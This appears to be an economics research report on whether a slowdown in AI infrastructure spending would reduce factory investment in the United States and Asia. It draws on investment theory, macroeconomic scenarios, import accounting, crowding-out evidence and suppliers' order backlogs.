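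These figures are weak evidence for a delay. They count orders that American manufacturers receive, many of them for data centres, so they mostly show that customers were still spending and show much less about whether the manufacturers were planning to expand their own plants. On that question, Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, told Reuters in October that surveys of companies' spending intentions pointed to a loss of momentum in core equipment investment. The table also ends before November, when shares fell most sharply, so it can't show any response to that fall.

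Even if managers did follow their share prices, a fall on this scale should have only a small effect. Lawrence Summers estimated in 1981, using American data, that a fall of 1 in *q* lowers yearly investment by about 3% of a firm's capital. Industrial shares fell by about 8% from July to late October. For a firm with no debt and a *q* of 2, that lowers *q* by 0.16 and yearly investment by about 0.5% of capital. If the firm had been investing 15% of its capital a year, its investment would fall by about 3%.

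Share prices also often fall without a later fall in investment. American shares lost about a fifth of their value on a single day in October 1987, but business investment grew in 1988. In a more recent case involving AI, technology shares fell 19% between December 2024 and April 2025, according to Adam Slater, an economist at Oxford Economics, cited in *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows* (Pringle, 2025). Yet Slater also found that American GDP would have barely grown in the first half of 2025 without technology investment.

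Robert Barro found in 1990 that changes in share prices helped predict the growth of American investment, and did so better than *q*. Olivier Blanchard, Changyong Rhee and Summers concluded in 1993 that share prices added little once they accounted for firms' underlying profits. Both findings could be true if share prices usually just move ahead of profits. A fall in share prices would then matter for investment if investors had learned something about demand, but not if they had only become more nervous.

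Memory makers pose a further difficulty, because *q* measures how investors value the plants a firm already owns, while the firm is deciding whether to build another. A chip shortage makes existing plants very valuable, but a new plant would ease the shortage. Memory shares could therefore fall a long way as profits from the shortage disappear, with little change in the case for a new plant, which may never have been as strong as the share price implied.

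### The value of waiting

A half-used chip plant is hard to sell for anything near its cost, so a firm that builds one can't easily reverse the decision. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm in this position may sensibly postpone a plant it expects to be profitable.

Suppose a plant costs 100. Within a year the firm will learn whether AI demand is strong or weak, and the two are equally likely. If the firm waits for the news and then builds, it loses 10 in profit from the delay.

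| | Value if demand is strong | Value if demand is weak | Average gain from building now | Average gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little uncertainty | 115 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Great uncertainty | 150 | 60 | 5 | 20 |

The plant is worth 105 on average in both rows, so building now gains 5. A firm that waits builds only after good news. With great uncertainty, it gains 150 − 10 − 100 = 40 if the news is good, which happens half the time, so waiting gains 20 on average and the firm should wait. With little uncertainty, waiting gains only 2.5 and the firm should build at once. Expected demand is the same in both cases, so a scare about AI could halt new projects in Korea or Taiwan even if every customer kept its orders.

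Measured effects of this kind come quickly but are fairly modest. Nicholas Bloom's *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009) examined jumps in American stock-market volatility since the 1960s, after events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 2001. Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months and began to rebound after about seven. This figure covers the whole economy, and investment in a single industry facing uncertainty could fall much further. But the rebound suggests that firms postponed many projects rather than abandoning them.

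In a 2007 study of British manufacturers, Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen compared investment by firms at the lower and upper quartiles of uncertainty. They found that the more uncertain firms typically responded half as much to a change in demand in the first year. Uncertain suppliers are slow to expand on good news and slow to cut back on bad news in case it turns out to be wrong. So uncertainty can bring forward the first fall in investment but also weaken the response when orders do drop.

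Long construction times may even reverse the argument that uncertainty delays investment. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that when a project takes years and the firm can abandon it partway, more uncertainty can make the firm start sooner. A memory maker that waits until 2028 to find out whether demand is strong will have no new plant ready if it is, and may lose customers to rivals. Starting now and stopping later if necessary could be the cheaper way to keep the choice open. If chipmakers think like this, uncertainty would lead them to keep starting plants, and any cutback would show up in whether they finish them.

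### Oxford Economics' technology downturn

The arguments so far concern suppliers one at a time, but Oxford Economics has modelled what would happen if shares, investment and trade all weakened together. *AI"金丝雀"拉响警报* (冯, 2026) reports that the latest version has four main channels. AI-related investment and Asian exports decline. The interest premium that companies pay on their bonds rises, which hurts investment unrelated to AI. Lower share prices make households poorer, so they consume less.

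The consultancy has published several versions over the past 14 months:

| Version | What goes wrong | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, centred on the US | Technology investment slows and shares fall | US growth of 0.8% in 2026; world growth of 2.0% instead of 2.5% |
| October 2025, international | Shares also fall sharply in other countries | World growth of 1.7% in 2026; GDP in Taiwan, Korea and several other economies at least 1.5% below baseline by 2027 |
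| July 2026 | US technology shares fall 25% over a year | World growth 1.1 percentage points below baseline in 2027 |
| Reported in October 2026 | Share prices and technology investment fall sharply | GDP in 2028 below baseline by 2% in the US and 1.4% in the eurozone |

The first two rows are from Pringle's 2025 article. The July version is from *The key global economic risks to watch* (Mealha, 2026). In it, Ryan Sweet, the consultancy's chief global economist, expects the shock to make the American economy "grind to a halt".

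In the July version, much of the damage occurs within about a year of share prices starting to fall. That supports a fast effect on GDP, though these figures, like Redwood's GDP forecasts, don't isolate factory investment. The speed also depends on the scenario, which starts with a fall in share prices. Share prices can affect consumption and borrowing costs before any data centre is finished. A slowdown that began with fewer data-centre plans, and didn't unsettle markets, would affect the economy more slowly.

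Some of the channels are also fairly weak on their own. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that American households spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose on shares. A $3 trillion loss would then reduce consumption by about $81 billion, which according to the post would probably not be enough to make the economy shrink. The post adds that a disorderly fall in markets would probably raise uncertainty and depress demand further, though no one knows by how much.

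Other institutions get results of a similar size. The International Monetary Fund's worst case lowers world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction* reports that the rating agency Fitch assumed a harsher shock, with American shares falling 35% in six months, and found that American GDP would fall by 0.6% in 2027.

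These are all scenarios, and Oxford Economics doesn't expect its own to happen soon. Its *2027 economic outlook* (2026) forecasts slower growth in AI investment and more volatile shares, without a bust. Michael Pearce, the firm's chief US economist, expects another strong year in 2027 (Pringle, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, 2026). The downturn that Slater modelled for 2026 didn't arrive, and American GDP grew by more than 2% in each of the first three quarters. In the survey that Econbrowser discusses, macroeconomists named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next American recession, but they most often answered that it would start in 2029 or later.

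The effect could most easily arrive sooner through the bond market. Oxford Economics warns that anxiety about AI financing could spread to other borrowers and raise their costs before the AI boom slows. A Korean carmaker or an American steelmaker might then shelve a new plant while hyperscalers were still increasing their spending every quarter.

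## The case for a small effect on domestic investment

Whether factory investment falls after three months or after a year matters little if the fall is small. Its size depends mainly on how much of a country's factory investment relies on AI orders:

fall in domestic industrial investment = (share that depends on AI × fall in that part) − increase elsewhere

If AI suppliers account for 5% of factory investment and cut that investment by 30%, the total falls by 1.5%, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. If they account for 40%, the same cut lowers the total by 12%. In either case, other firms could offset some of the decline by investing more.

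The argument for a small effect is strongest for the United States, which buys most of its AI equipment from abroad.

### How imports offset AI investment in GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it from what people, firms and governments buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose an American company imports a server for $90,000 and sells it to a data centre for $100,000. Investment rises by $100,000 and imports by $90,000, so GDP rises by $10,000. Statisticians subtract the import because the investment figure includes it, not because it reduces American production. If the data centre cancels the order, investment falls by $100,000, but most of the lost production is in another country.

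Estimates that don't subtract imports make AI look far more important to American growth. James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, found that technology investment was equal to 50.2% of American growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 before subtracting imports. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve estimated that AI-related spending added about 0.73 points to annualized GDP growth of 2.1% in the first quarter, or roughly a third of the total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That figure already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without that subtraction, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points, or more than half of growth.

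Subtracting imports can also understate the domestic contribution of AI spending. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, and official statistics may not record all of its American profits as exports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimated that, after subtracting imports, technology investment accounted for about 20% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. When they instead measured the output of American technology industries, the contribution was about 40% in the first half of the year. Some of that output would be at risk if hyperscalers bought fewer chips.

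Three economists considered in November what would happen if the boom ended:

| Economist | What happens | Effect on the American economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menzie Chinn | AI investment and the related imports recede together, leaving share prices aside | Close to none |
| Neil Shearing | AI investment pulls back | About 0.3 points off GDP growth |
| Jason Furman | The data-centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | About 0.5 points off growth in the first year and 0.25 in the second |

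Chinn's result, in Econbrowser, depends on multipliers, which measure the total change in GDP for each dollar of an initial change in spending. If the multipliers for investment and imports are about the same, their effects roughly cancel out. EconoTimes reports Shearing's estimate along with his view that economies supplying the equipment, particularly Taiwan and Korea, would suffer more.

The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), which uses FRB/US, a Federal Reserve model with 284 equations, to estimate how the economy would have developed without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices doubled the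 estimate to 0.6%.

The three results all rest on the high import share, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. In Furman's model, a fall in spending also has nearly the same effect as a rise, in reverse, and people form expectations from past patterns. The model can therefore hardly represent a panic in which lenders suddenly refuse to finance anything connected with AI. Oxford Economics included wider bond-market stress in the latest version of its downturn scenario and found a loss of 2% of American GDP by 2028.

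### American factories have little to lose

Most of the domestic part of AI spending appears to go to construction firms, which suggests that the effect on factories is small. The small effect on GDP isn't enough to show this, because the domestic part could all be going to manufacturers.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus with a capacity of one gigawatt costs about $41 billion. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus is computing equipment, and one-third is buildings and power infrastructure. Furman assumes that close to 90% of computers come from abroad, but only about 10% of construction. Together these give a rough division of the money:

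| | Total | Spent abroad | Spent in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing equipment | $27 billion | $25 billion | $3 billion |
| Buildings and power | $14 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| Whole campus | $41 billion | $26 billion | $15 billion |

(The figures don't add exactly because of rounding.)

On these numbers, 63% of the money leaves the country, less than Furman's 75%. The true share is probably between the two, because power infrastructure includes transformers and other equipment that the United States often imports. At 63%, the domestic part of the boom would be about 50% larger than Furman assumed, but still small.

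American factories receive the $3 billion for computing equipment. They also receive an unknown part of the $12 billion by supplying goods such as generators, cooling equipment and steel. Most of the rest pays for construction. Cancelling a campus would therefore take a lot of work away from American builders but have much less effect on manufacturers' plans for new factories.

Shearing notes that American equipment production played a larger role in the dot-com boom than in the AI boom, and Capital Economics, his firm, says that the United States now imports nearly all its computer hardware. An AI slowdown would therefore probably do less damage to American factories than the dot-com bust would suggest.

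The boom hasn't produced a general rise in factory building either. Furman reports that spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22% over the past year while data-centre spending surged. AI orders may have kept it from falling further, but there has been no general rise for an AI downturn to reverse. Some suppliers are much more exposed than the average. A transformer maker that has doubled its plant for data-centre customers could suffer badly with little effect on the national figures.

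### Why the same imports expose Asia

Most of the money that the United States spends on imported AI infrastructure goes to factories in Asia and Mexico. With a high import share, more of a spending slowdown would therefore fall on those factories rather than on the American economy.

Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, used American data from 1993 to 2019 to isolate episodes in which new technology lastingly lowered the price of equipment relative to consumer goods, which encouraged American firms to invest. They then estimated how GDP in other countries responded within a year. The response depended on whether a country sold technology goods. Taiwan and Korea responded more strongly than their total trade with the United States would suggest, while Canada, a much closer trading partner, responded only modestly.

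These estimates concern GDP, and they describe technological progress that raised investment. Using them to predict a slump assumes that losing orders has the same effect in reverse. They are still good evidence that a small loss for the American economy can be a large one for Taiwan.

Taiwan has a lot to lose from an AI slowdown. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research raised its forecast for the island's 2026 growth to 10.38%, but warned that the AI boom had become a major uncertainty (Chuang, 2026, *TIER lifts Taiwan 2026 growth forecast and flags AI bubble risks*). AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of China, Japan, Korea and Southeast Asia, calculated that if global AI investment kept growing, but only at its 2024 rate, growth in these economies would drop to 2.5% in 2027, compared with 4.1% forecast for 2026 (高, 2026, *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？*). Apart from the pandemic,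 that would be their weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

A country can export a lot of AI hardware and still have limited exposure to a slowdown, because its exports contain imported parts. Capital Economics estimates that Mexico keeps only about a third of the value of its AI-related exports. On that estimate, when a Mexican server plant loses a $100 million order, about $67 million of the loss falls on the countries that supply the chips and other parts.

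Chetan Ahya of Morgan Stanley argues that even Asia would feel only a small effect. He puts AI spending and chipmakers' capital spending in Asia at about $380 billion this year, compared with $900 billion for energy and $12 trillion for capital spending of all kinds. AI and chips are about 3% of the total. If that spending fell by a fifth, the loss would be $76 billion, less than the $100 billion increase he expects in energy spending in 2027.

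That comparison works for Asia as a whole but not for each country in it. Chipmakers' spending is concentrated in a few places, including Taiwan and Korea, while a large part of the $12 trillion is in China. A new power line in India brings no work to a Taiwanese firm that builds clean rooms for chip plants. AMRO's chief economist, Dong He, described the region's momentum as genuine but uneven, with only moderate domestic demand in some economies, according to Morningstar's *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (2026). Ahya also limits his claim to a mild slowdown. He thinks a collapse in American AI spending to between $300 billion and $400 billion would be a serious problem for the region, though he considers it a remote possibility.

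### Would other firms invest more?

A slowdown in AI spending might help other firms invest. Economists call it crowding out when one group's spending makes workers, equipment or money too scarce or expensive for others. If AI spending is crowding out other investment, a food company that has postponed a factory could go ahead once the hyperscalers cut back.

AI projects compete with other firms in several ways:

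- **Construction workers.** Builders earn gross margins on data centres that are more than twice those on non-technology projects, according to Goldman Sachs research cited in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They have good reason to turn other customers away.
- **Equipment.** Data centres bid for some of the same goods as other buildings, including cooling systems, as Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) points out.
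- **Money.** The five hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, Van Nieuwerburgh finds, and they increasingly rely on outside finance. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?* warns that dearer borrowing could squeeze firms outside AI that want to finance new factories.

The investment figures look consistent with this. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that American data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because many kinds of investment outside technology fell relative to GDP. Chinn's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that real business investment excluding information equipment,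 software, data centres and power structures is below its recent peak.

Furman, however, finds that business investment is now at its highest share of GDP since 1982, which seems to contradict McKinsey. The findings probably differ because McKinsey's three years end around the end of 2025, before much of this year's surge, and because the two measures cover different things. If total investment has started to rise, AI can't be displacing other investment dollar for dollar.

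Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a drop of 0.7 points. AI spending rose 1.3 points above its trend. If AI spending caused the whole drop, each extra dollar of it displaced about 54 cents of other investment. This rough estimate is probably too high, because it assumes nothing else contributed to the drop. It could be too low only if other investment would otherwise have grown faster than the economy.

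A falling share of GDP also doesn't mean firms spent less. If GDP in current dollars grew about 5% a year over this period, investment outside AI still rose by roughly 9% before adjusting for inflation. Furman's 16.1% is too large to be business investment alone, so it must include housing, and housing is weak evidence about investment in factories.

### Crowding out or coincidence

All these figures show that AI investment rose while other investment weakened, but the two trends could be unrelated. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, lists crowding out as only one possible reason for the weakness.

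Prices can help distinguish crowding out from weak demand outside AI. If AI is taking resources from other firms, those resources should become more expensive, whereas weak demand would make them cheaper. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these increases have been large enough to raise overall inflation. This is good evidence that buyers are competing for chips, but weaker evidence that AI is crowding out other industrial investment, because a firm building a food factory, for example, needs electricians and a loan much more than it needs memory chips.

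The pattern across industries gives less support to crowding out. Furman finds that office and warehouse construction each fell 13%, in addition to the drop in factory construction. All three had reasons to fall without AI. Subsidies for chip and battery plants had lifted factory construction to a record by 2024, remote work had reduced the need for offices, and companies had built a great many warehouses during the pandemic. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics also found early this year that American equipment investment would have been shrinking without AI, and called the decline "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). A decline almost everywhere points to a cause that affects every firm, since a shortage of electricians or cooling systems would hurt some industries much more than others.

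Tariffs may be one reason for weak investment outside AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* describes Michael Waugh's calculation that AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 4.5% in 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods. The government made equipment more expensive for firms outside AI while exempting much of what data centres buy, and a slowdown in AI would not relieve those firms of the tariffs.

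High interest rates are another explanation, and the one Chinn favours. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have caused the initial rise, but it may be helping to keep rates high now. Furman argues that AI adds demand to an economy that already has full employment and inflation above target, so the central bank has to hold back spending elsewhere, particularly on housing. This would still be crowding out, but it would work through borrowing costs and affect firms that have never competed with data centres for resources.

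Most likely, AI spending crowds out some investment by raising interest rates and competing for a few scarce inputs, while tariffs and the end of earlier building booms explain much of the remaining weakness. If so, a slowdown would free some resources, but much less than the 54 cents per dollar calculated above.

How much other firms could use the resources freed by a slowdown in AI spending would depend on its cause. If hyperscalers cut back because they couldn't get enough electricity, lenders would have more money for other firms. If they cut back because lenders had lost confidence, other firms might also find it harder to borrow. Even with cheaper loans, a manufacturer has to choose a site and design a plant before building, so AI-related investment could fall well before other investment rises. A new food factory in the United States also would not replace lost orders for a chip plant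 in Taiwan.

### China's own demand

China has two possible offsets at home. It could build more data centres of its own, and its manufacturers could replace foreign suppliers.

Asian AI spending would have to grow quickly to make up for a large fall in American spending. Ahya puts AI capital spending in all of Asia at about $130 billion this year, compared with about $600 billion in the United States by Goldman's count. Replacing a 10% fall in American spending would require Asia's to rise by nearly half. But China's factories receive only some of the American orders, so they would need to replace only those. They may also find customers elsewhere. Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* finds that countries politically close to China are more likely to use Chinese cloud technology, which gives Chinese suppliers a market that doesn't depend on American spending.

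Replacing foreign suppliers can support domestic investment even when demand is falling. Suppose Chinese companies spend $100 billion on chips and buy $30 billion of them from domestic makers. If total spending then falls to $80 billion but the domestic share rises from 30% to 50%, domestic makers sell $40 billion, a third more than before, and would need new plants despite the slump. Security concerns also give the government a reason to keep supporting such plants when they don't look profitable.

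Chinese chipmakers might have the money to build the plants. Rhee Chang-yong, a former governor of the Bank of Korea, warned in September that they could catch up quickly if they invested their growing cash reserves during a downturn (Lee, 2026, *Korea still riding AI investment supercycle, but risks are building*). Rhee was describing a risk to Korea, which would face more competition from those plants just as demand weakened. Because his warning concerns what Chinese firms could do, it is weaker evidence than orders or construction starts.

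The factory investment that China would need to replace looks manageable. CICC estimated that electronics investment driven by AI exports added only 0.16 percentage points to nominal GDP growth in early 2026. The exports themselves added 1.1 points, so China could replace all the lost investment and still lose much more in production.

Other sectors are poorly placed to replace lost AI-related investment. China's total fixed-asset investment fell 7.2% in the first nine months of 2026, and Capital Economics attributes more than half of the country's quarterly growth in the second quarter, directly or indirectly, to AI. New investment would therefore have to come largely from computing and chips, or from the state. It might also go to firms other than those losing orders. A company that makes optical modules for American data centres gains little from a new memory plant in Wuhan, and could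 close a production line while national electronics investment was still rising.

### When an offset looks like a delay

An offset can make suppliers appear to respond slowly when they have responded at once. In this invented example, suppliers to the AI industry start cutting investment in quarter 2, as soon as their orders fall, while a government programme temporarily raises investment by other manufacturers:

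| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI suppliers' investment | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Other factory investment | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |

Total investment doesn't fall until quarter 6, a year after orders did. The suppliers had finished cutting by quarter 4, and the total fell later because the government programme was ending. An economist who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that factory investment follows AI orders with a one-year lag.

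The Chinese broker's estimate of a one-year delay may have this problem, because in the same note the broker expects investment to hold up partly thanks to domestic computing and local alternatives to foreign parts. Both would support investment even if exporters cut theirs immediately.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If suppliers are finishing plants they have already started, their investment will fall when the plants are complete, unless new orders arrive first. If other firms are filling the gap, total investment may never fall, or may fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Separate figures for AI suppliers would show which is happening. In a delay, suppliers' spending on existing projects stays high while they start fewer new ones, whereas in an offset their spending drops early and another industry's rises.

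## How order backlogs delay a downturn, and when they fail to

A factory with two years of orders can run at full speed long after its customers stop placing new ones, and much of the case for a delay depends on this. But the backlog sustains production only if customers take delivery. Even then, it won't sustain investment if the owner no longer wants a bigger factory.

### How long a backlog lasts

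An order backlog consists of orders that a firm has accepted but not yet delivered. It changes each month according to an identity:

backlog at month's end = opening backlog + new orders − deliveries − cancellations

Dell, the American server maker, began the quarter ending in October 2025 with $11.7 billion of unfilled orders for AI servers. It took $12.3 billion of new orders and shipped $5.6 billion of servers. That leaves $18.4 billion, the backlog Dell reported, so either cancellations were negligible or Dell had already subtracted them from its new orders.

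The identity also shows how long a firm can keep working after orders fall. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 machines a month and has a backlog of 1,800. Its backlog cover, the backlog divided by monthly deliveries, is 18 months. New orders then drop from 150 a month to 60. The firm wants to keep at least 600 orders in hand so that it can plan its work and buy parts in time. If it holds deliveries at 100, the backlog shrinks by 40 a month:

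months of steady deliveries = (1,800 − 600) / (100 − 60) = 30

If customers cancel 30% of the backlog at once, 1,260 orders remain and the firm can hold deliveries steady for only 660 / 40 = 16.5 months. The result also depends heavily on how far new orders fall:

| New orders a month | Steady deliveries, no cancellations | Steady deliveries, 30% of backlog cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 60 months | 33 months |
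| 60 | 30 months | 16.5 months |
| 30 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 7 months |

Before any cancellations, the firm has 18 months of cover in every row, so cover alone is a poor guide to how long production will hold up. These figures are also upper limits, because a firm that kept deliveries at 100 for 30 months would then have to cut them to 60 overnight, and most managers would slow production earlier.

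Postponements don't appear in the identity. If customers ask the firm to deliver 80 machines a month instead of 100, the orders stay in the backlog, and cover rises from 18 months to 22.5 even though business has worsened. This could easily happen with AI equipment, because a data centre that lacks one component may have no use for the others. A server maker whose customers are waiting for transformers could report a record backlog while its production slows. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April that nearly half of the American data-centre projects planned for this year would be late or cancelled, with electrical equipment in short supply. In November, Chen's *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (2026) described worries that companies might defer hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending.

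### Why a full order book may not protect investment

A backlog gives existing factories work, but a supplier's decision to expand depends on whether it still expects to need more capacity. Suppose the firm in the example had planned to raise its output from 100 machines a month to 150 to match its orders. Once orders drop to 60, the bigger factory would get through the spare 1,200 orders in 13 months instead of 30, and would then have orders for only 60 of the 150 machines it could make each month. The firm would do better to drop the expansion immediately and run its existing plant at full capacity for 30 months, so its investment in new capacity would fall two and a half years before its production.

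Something like this has happened in the wind business of the turbine maker GE Vernova. These figures come from GE Vernova's *2025 Form 10-K*, its annual filing to American regulators:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind turbines ordered | 2,290 | 1,212 | 854 | −63% |
| Wind turbines sold | 2,225 | 1,778 | 1,518 | −32% |
| Equipment backlog at year's end | $13.7 billion | $10.7 billion | $9.1 billion | −34% |

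Sales fell only half as much as orders because the company was working through its backlog. Yet despite the backlog, its blade-making subsidiary, LM Wind Power, was already shrinking its network of plants. The company also had other reasons to close capacity, since the wind business lost money in all three years.

A backlog can keep a manufacturer adding capacity if the queue is so long that customers may refuse to wait. By the end of June 2026, customers had signed up for 116 gigawatts (GW) of GE Vernova's gas turbines, according to *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). The company expected to be making 20 GW a year by the third quarter. At that rate, the last customer in the queue would wait almost six years. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is now taking reservations for delivery in 2031.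 Customers facing that wait may buy from a rival or find another source of power, so extra capacity can bring in sales the company would otherwise lose, even if new orders slow. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

A backlog also supports investment better when the investment pays for itself quickly. GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding machines to existing plants, with about 325 installed by mid-2026. A machine that pays for itself in three years is easy to justify with a five-year backlog, but a chip plant takes much longer to recover its cost.

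ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuit patterns on chips, is in a similar position to GE Vernova. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, for a total increase of 69% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years and is looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). The shortage is large enough that ASML would still want the extra capacity if customers trimmed their plans somewhat. However, the shortage partly reflects customers' forecasts, which they can revise more easily than orders.

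### Chipmaking tools on order for 2028

For Korea and Taiwan, the equipment orders that chipmakers place are a better guide to future investment than the chip orders they receive. SK hynix's sales contracts keep its existing lines busy, but a machine it orders for a Korean plant counts as Korean facility investment when it is delivered. Toolmakers' backlogs are therefore a partial record of the factory investment still to come in Asia.

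Those backlogs now stretch unusually far ahead. In November, 권 (2026), in *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다*, reported that the five leading toolmakers (Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) had nearly settled their contracts for delivery in 2028. Some had begun discussing purchase orders for 2029. That is one to two years earlier than usual:

| | Normally | In November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
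| Contract talks begin | 6–12 months before installation | two to three years before delivery |
| Lead time, from purchase order to delivery | 3–6 months | more than twice as long, and over two years for some tools |

ASML's customers are already eager to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

Longer lead times strengthen the case for a delay. If *θ*, Kalecki's interval between order and delivery, is five months, the machinery investment of a chipmaker that stops ordering tools today will drop in the spring. If it is two years, deliveries could continue until the end of 2028, well beyond the one-year delay the Chinese broker estimated. But deliveries will continue that long only if chipmakers accept the tools when they are ready.

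Tool orders offered much less protection a year ago. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended October 26, 2025* gives a backlog of $15.0 billion, of which the company expected to deliver 69%, or about $10.4 billion, within 12 months. Applied Materials (2026) reported record revenue of $9.12 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 25% from a year earlier, which implies that sales had been running at about $29 billion a year. Orders due within 12 months therefore covered only about a third of the next year's sales, even if sales didn't grow. Nearly half the backlog was for services and spare parts, which add little to factory investment.

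### Turbines, transformers and servers

Suppliers of power equipment have the longest order books, although reservations account for more than half of the gas turbine total:

| Equipment | Supplier and date | Order book | Cover at the sales rate of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking tools and services | Applied Materials, October 2025 | $15.0 billion | 6 months |
| Gas turbines, firm orders | GE Vernova, June 2026 | 53 GW | 2.7 years |
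| Gas turbines, including reservations | GE Vernova, June 2026 | 116 GW | 5.8 years |
| Transformers and other grid equipment | GE Vernova, December 2025 | about $30 billion | over 4 years |
| AI servers | Dell, October 2025 | $18.4 billion | 10 months |

(Turbine cover assumes output of 20 GW a year.)

The grid figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the power and wind backlogs from GE Vernova's total equipment backlog. It is consistent with the roughly $26 billion that GE Vernova (2025) reported for the end of September 2025. Besides transformers, the estimate covers switchgear and long-distance transmission systems, which can take years to install, so a customer who wants only a transformer should have a shorter wait. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for a large power transformer in mid-2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years.

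GE Vernova's backlog, including services, had grown to $197 billion by the end of September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Equipment made up about $104 billion of that, up from $64 billion nine months earlier. Part of the increase comes from higher prices, since the company expects its gas equipment to sell for almost 50% more per kilowatt on average in 2026 than in 2025. The backlog's growth in dollars therefore overstates the growth in factory work.

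Other turbine makers also have order backlogs. Siemens Energy's was 69 GW in August, and Mitsubishi's was 35 GW for its largest models (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

Much of the demand for gas turbines would continue if AI spending slowed. ServerNews reports that data-centre operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers. Their share of the capacity on order could be larger, and some utilities are buying turbines to supply data centres. Even so, other customers might take a cancelled turbine, whereas high-bandwidth memory has hardly any buyers outside AI.

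### What customers lose by cancelling

Suppliers may use deposits, cancellation fees or long-term supply agreements to try to hold customers to their orders. Deposits are taken when the customer orders or reserves a place in the queue. Cancellation fees often rise as work on the order progresses. In a long-term supply agreement, the customer promises to buy a certain quantity over several years and sometimes to pay for any shortfall.

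All of these make it more expensive to cancel an order. Suppose a chipmaker has ordered a tool for $100 million and would lose a $20 million deposit by cancelling. It still owes $80 million, so it will take the tool if the tool is worth at least that much to it. In a mild slowdown the tool might be worth $90 million, and the chipmaker would accept it. In a slump the tool might be worth only $60 million, and the chipmaker and other customers on the same terms would cancel. Deposits can therefore prevent nearly all cancellations in an ordinary year but fail in a slump, when a supplier most needs them.

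Company filings give some information about cancellation terms, but they define backlog differently. GE Vernova excludes orders that customers can cancel without "a substantive penalty". Applied Materials counts accepted written orders, and warns that customers may delay delivery, or cancel before shipment, "subject to possible cancellation penalties". GE Vernova's backlog is therefore probably firmer, though neither company's figure shows how large the penalties are.

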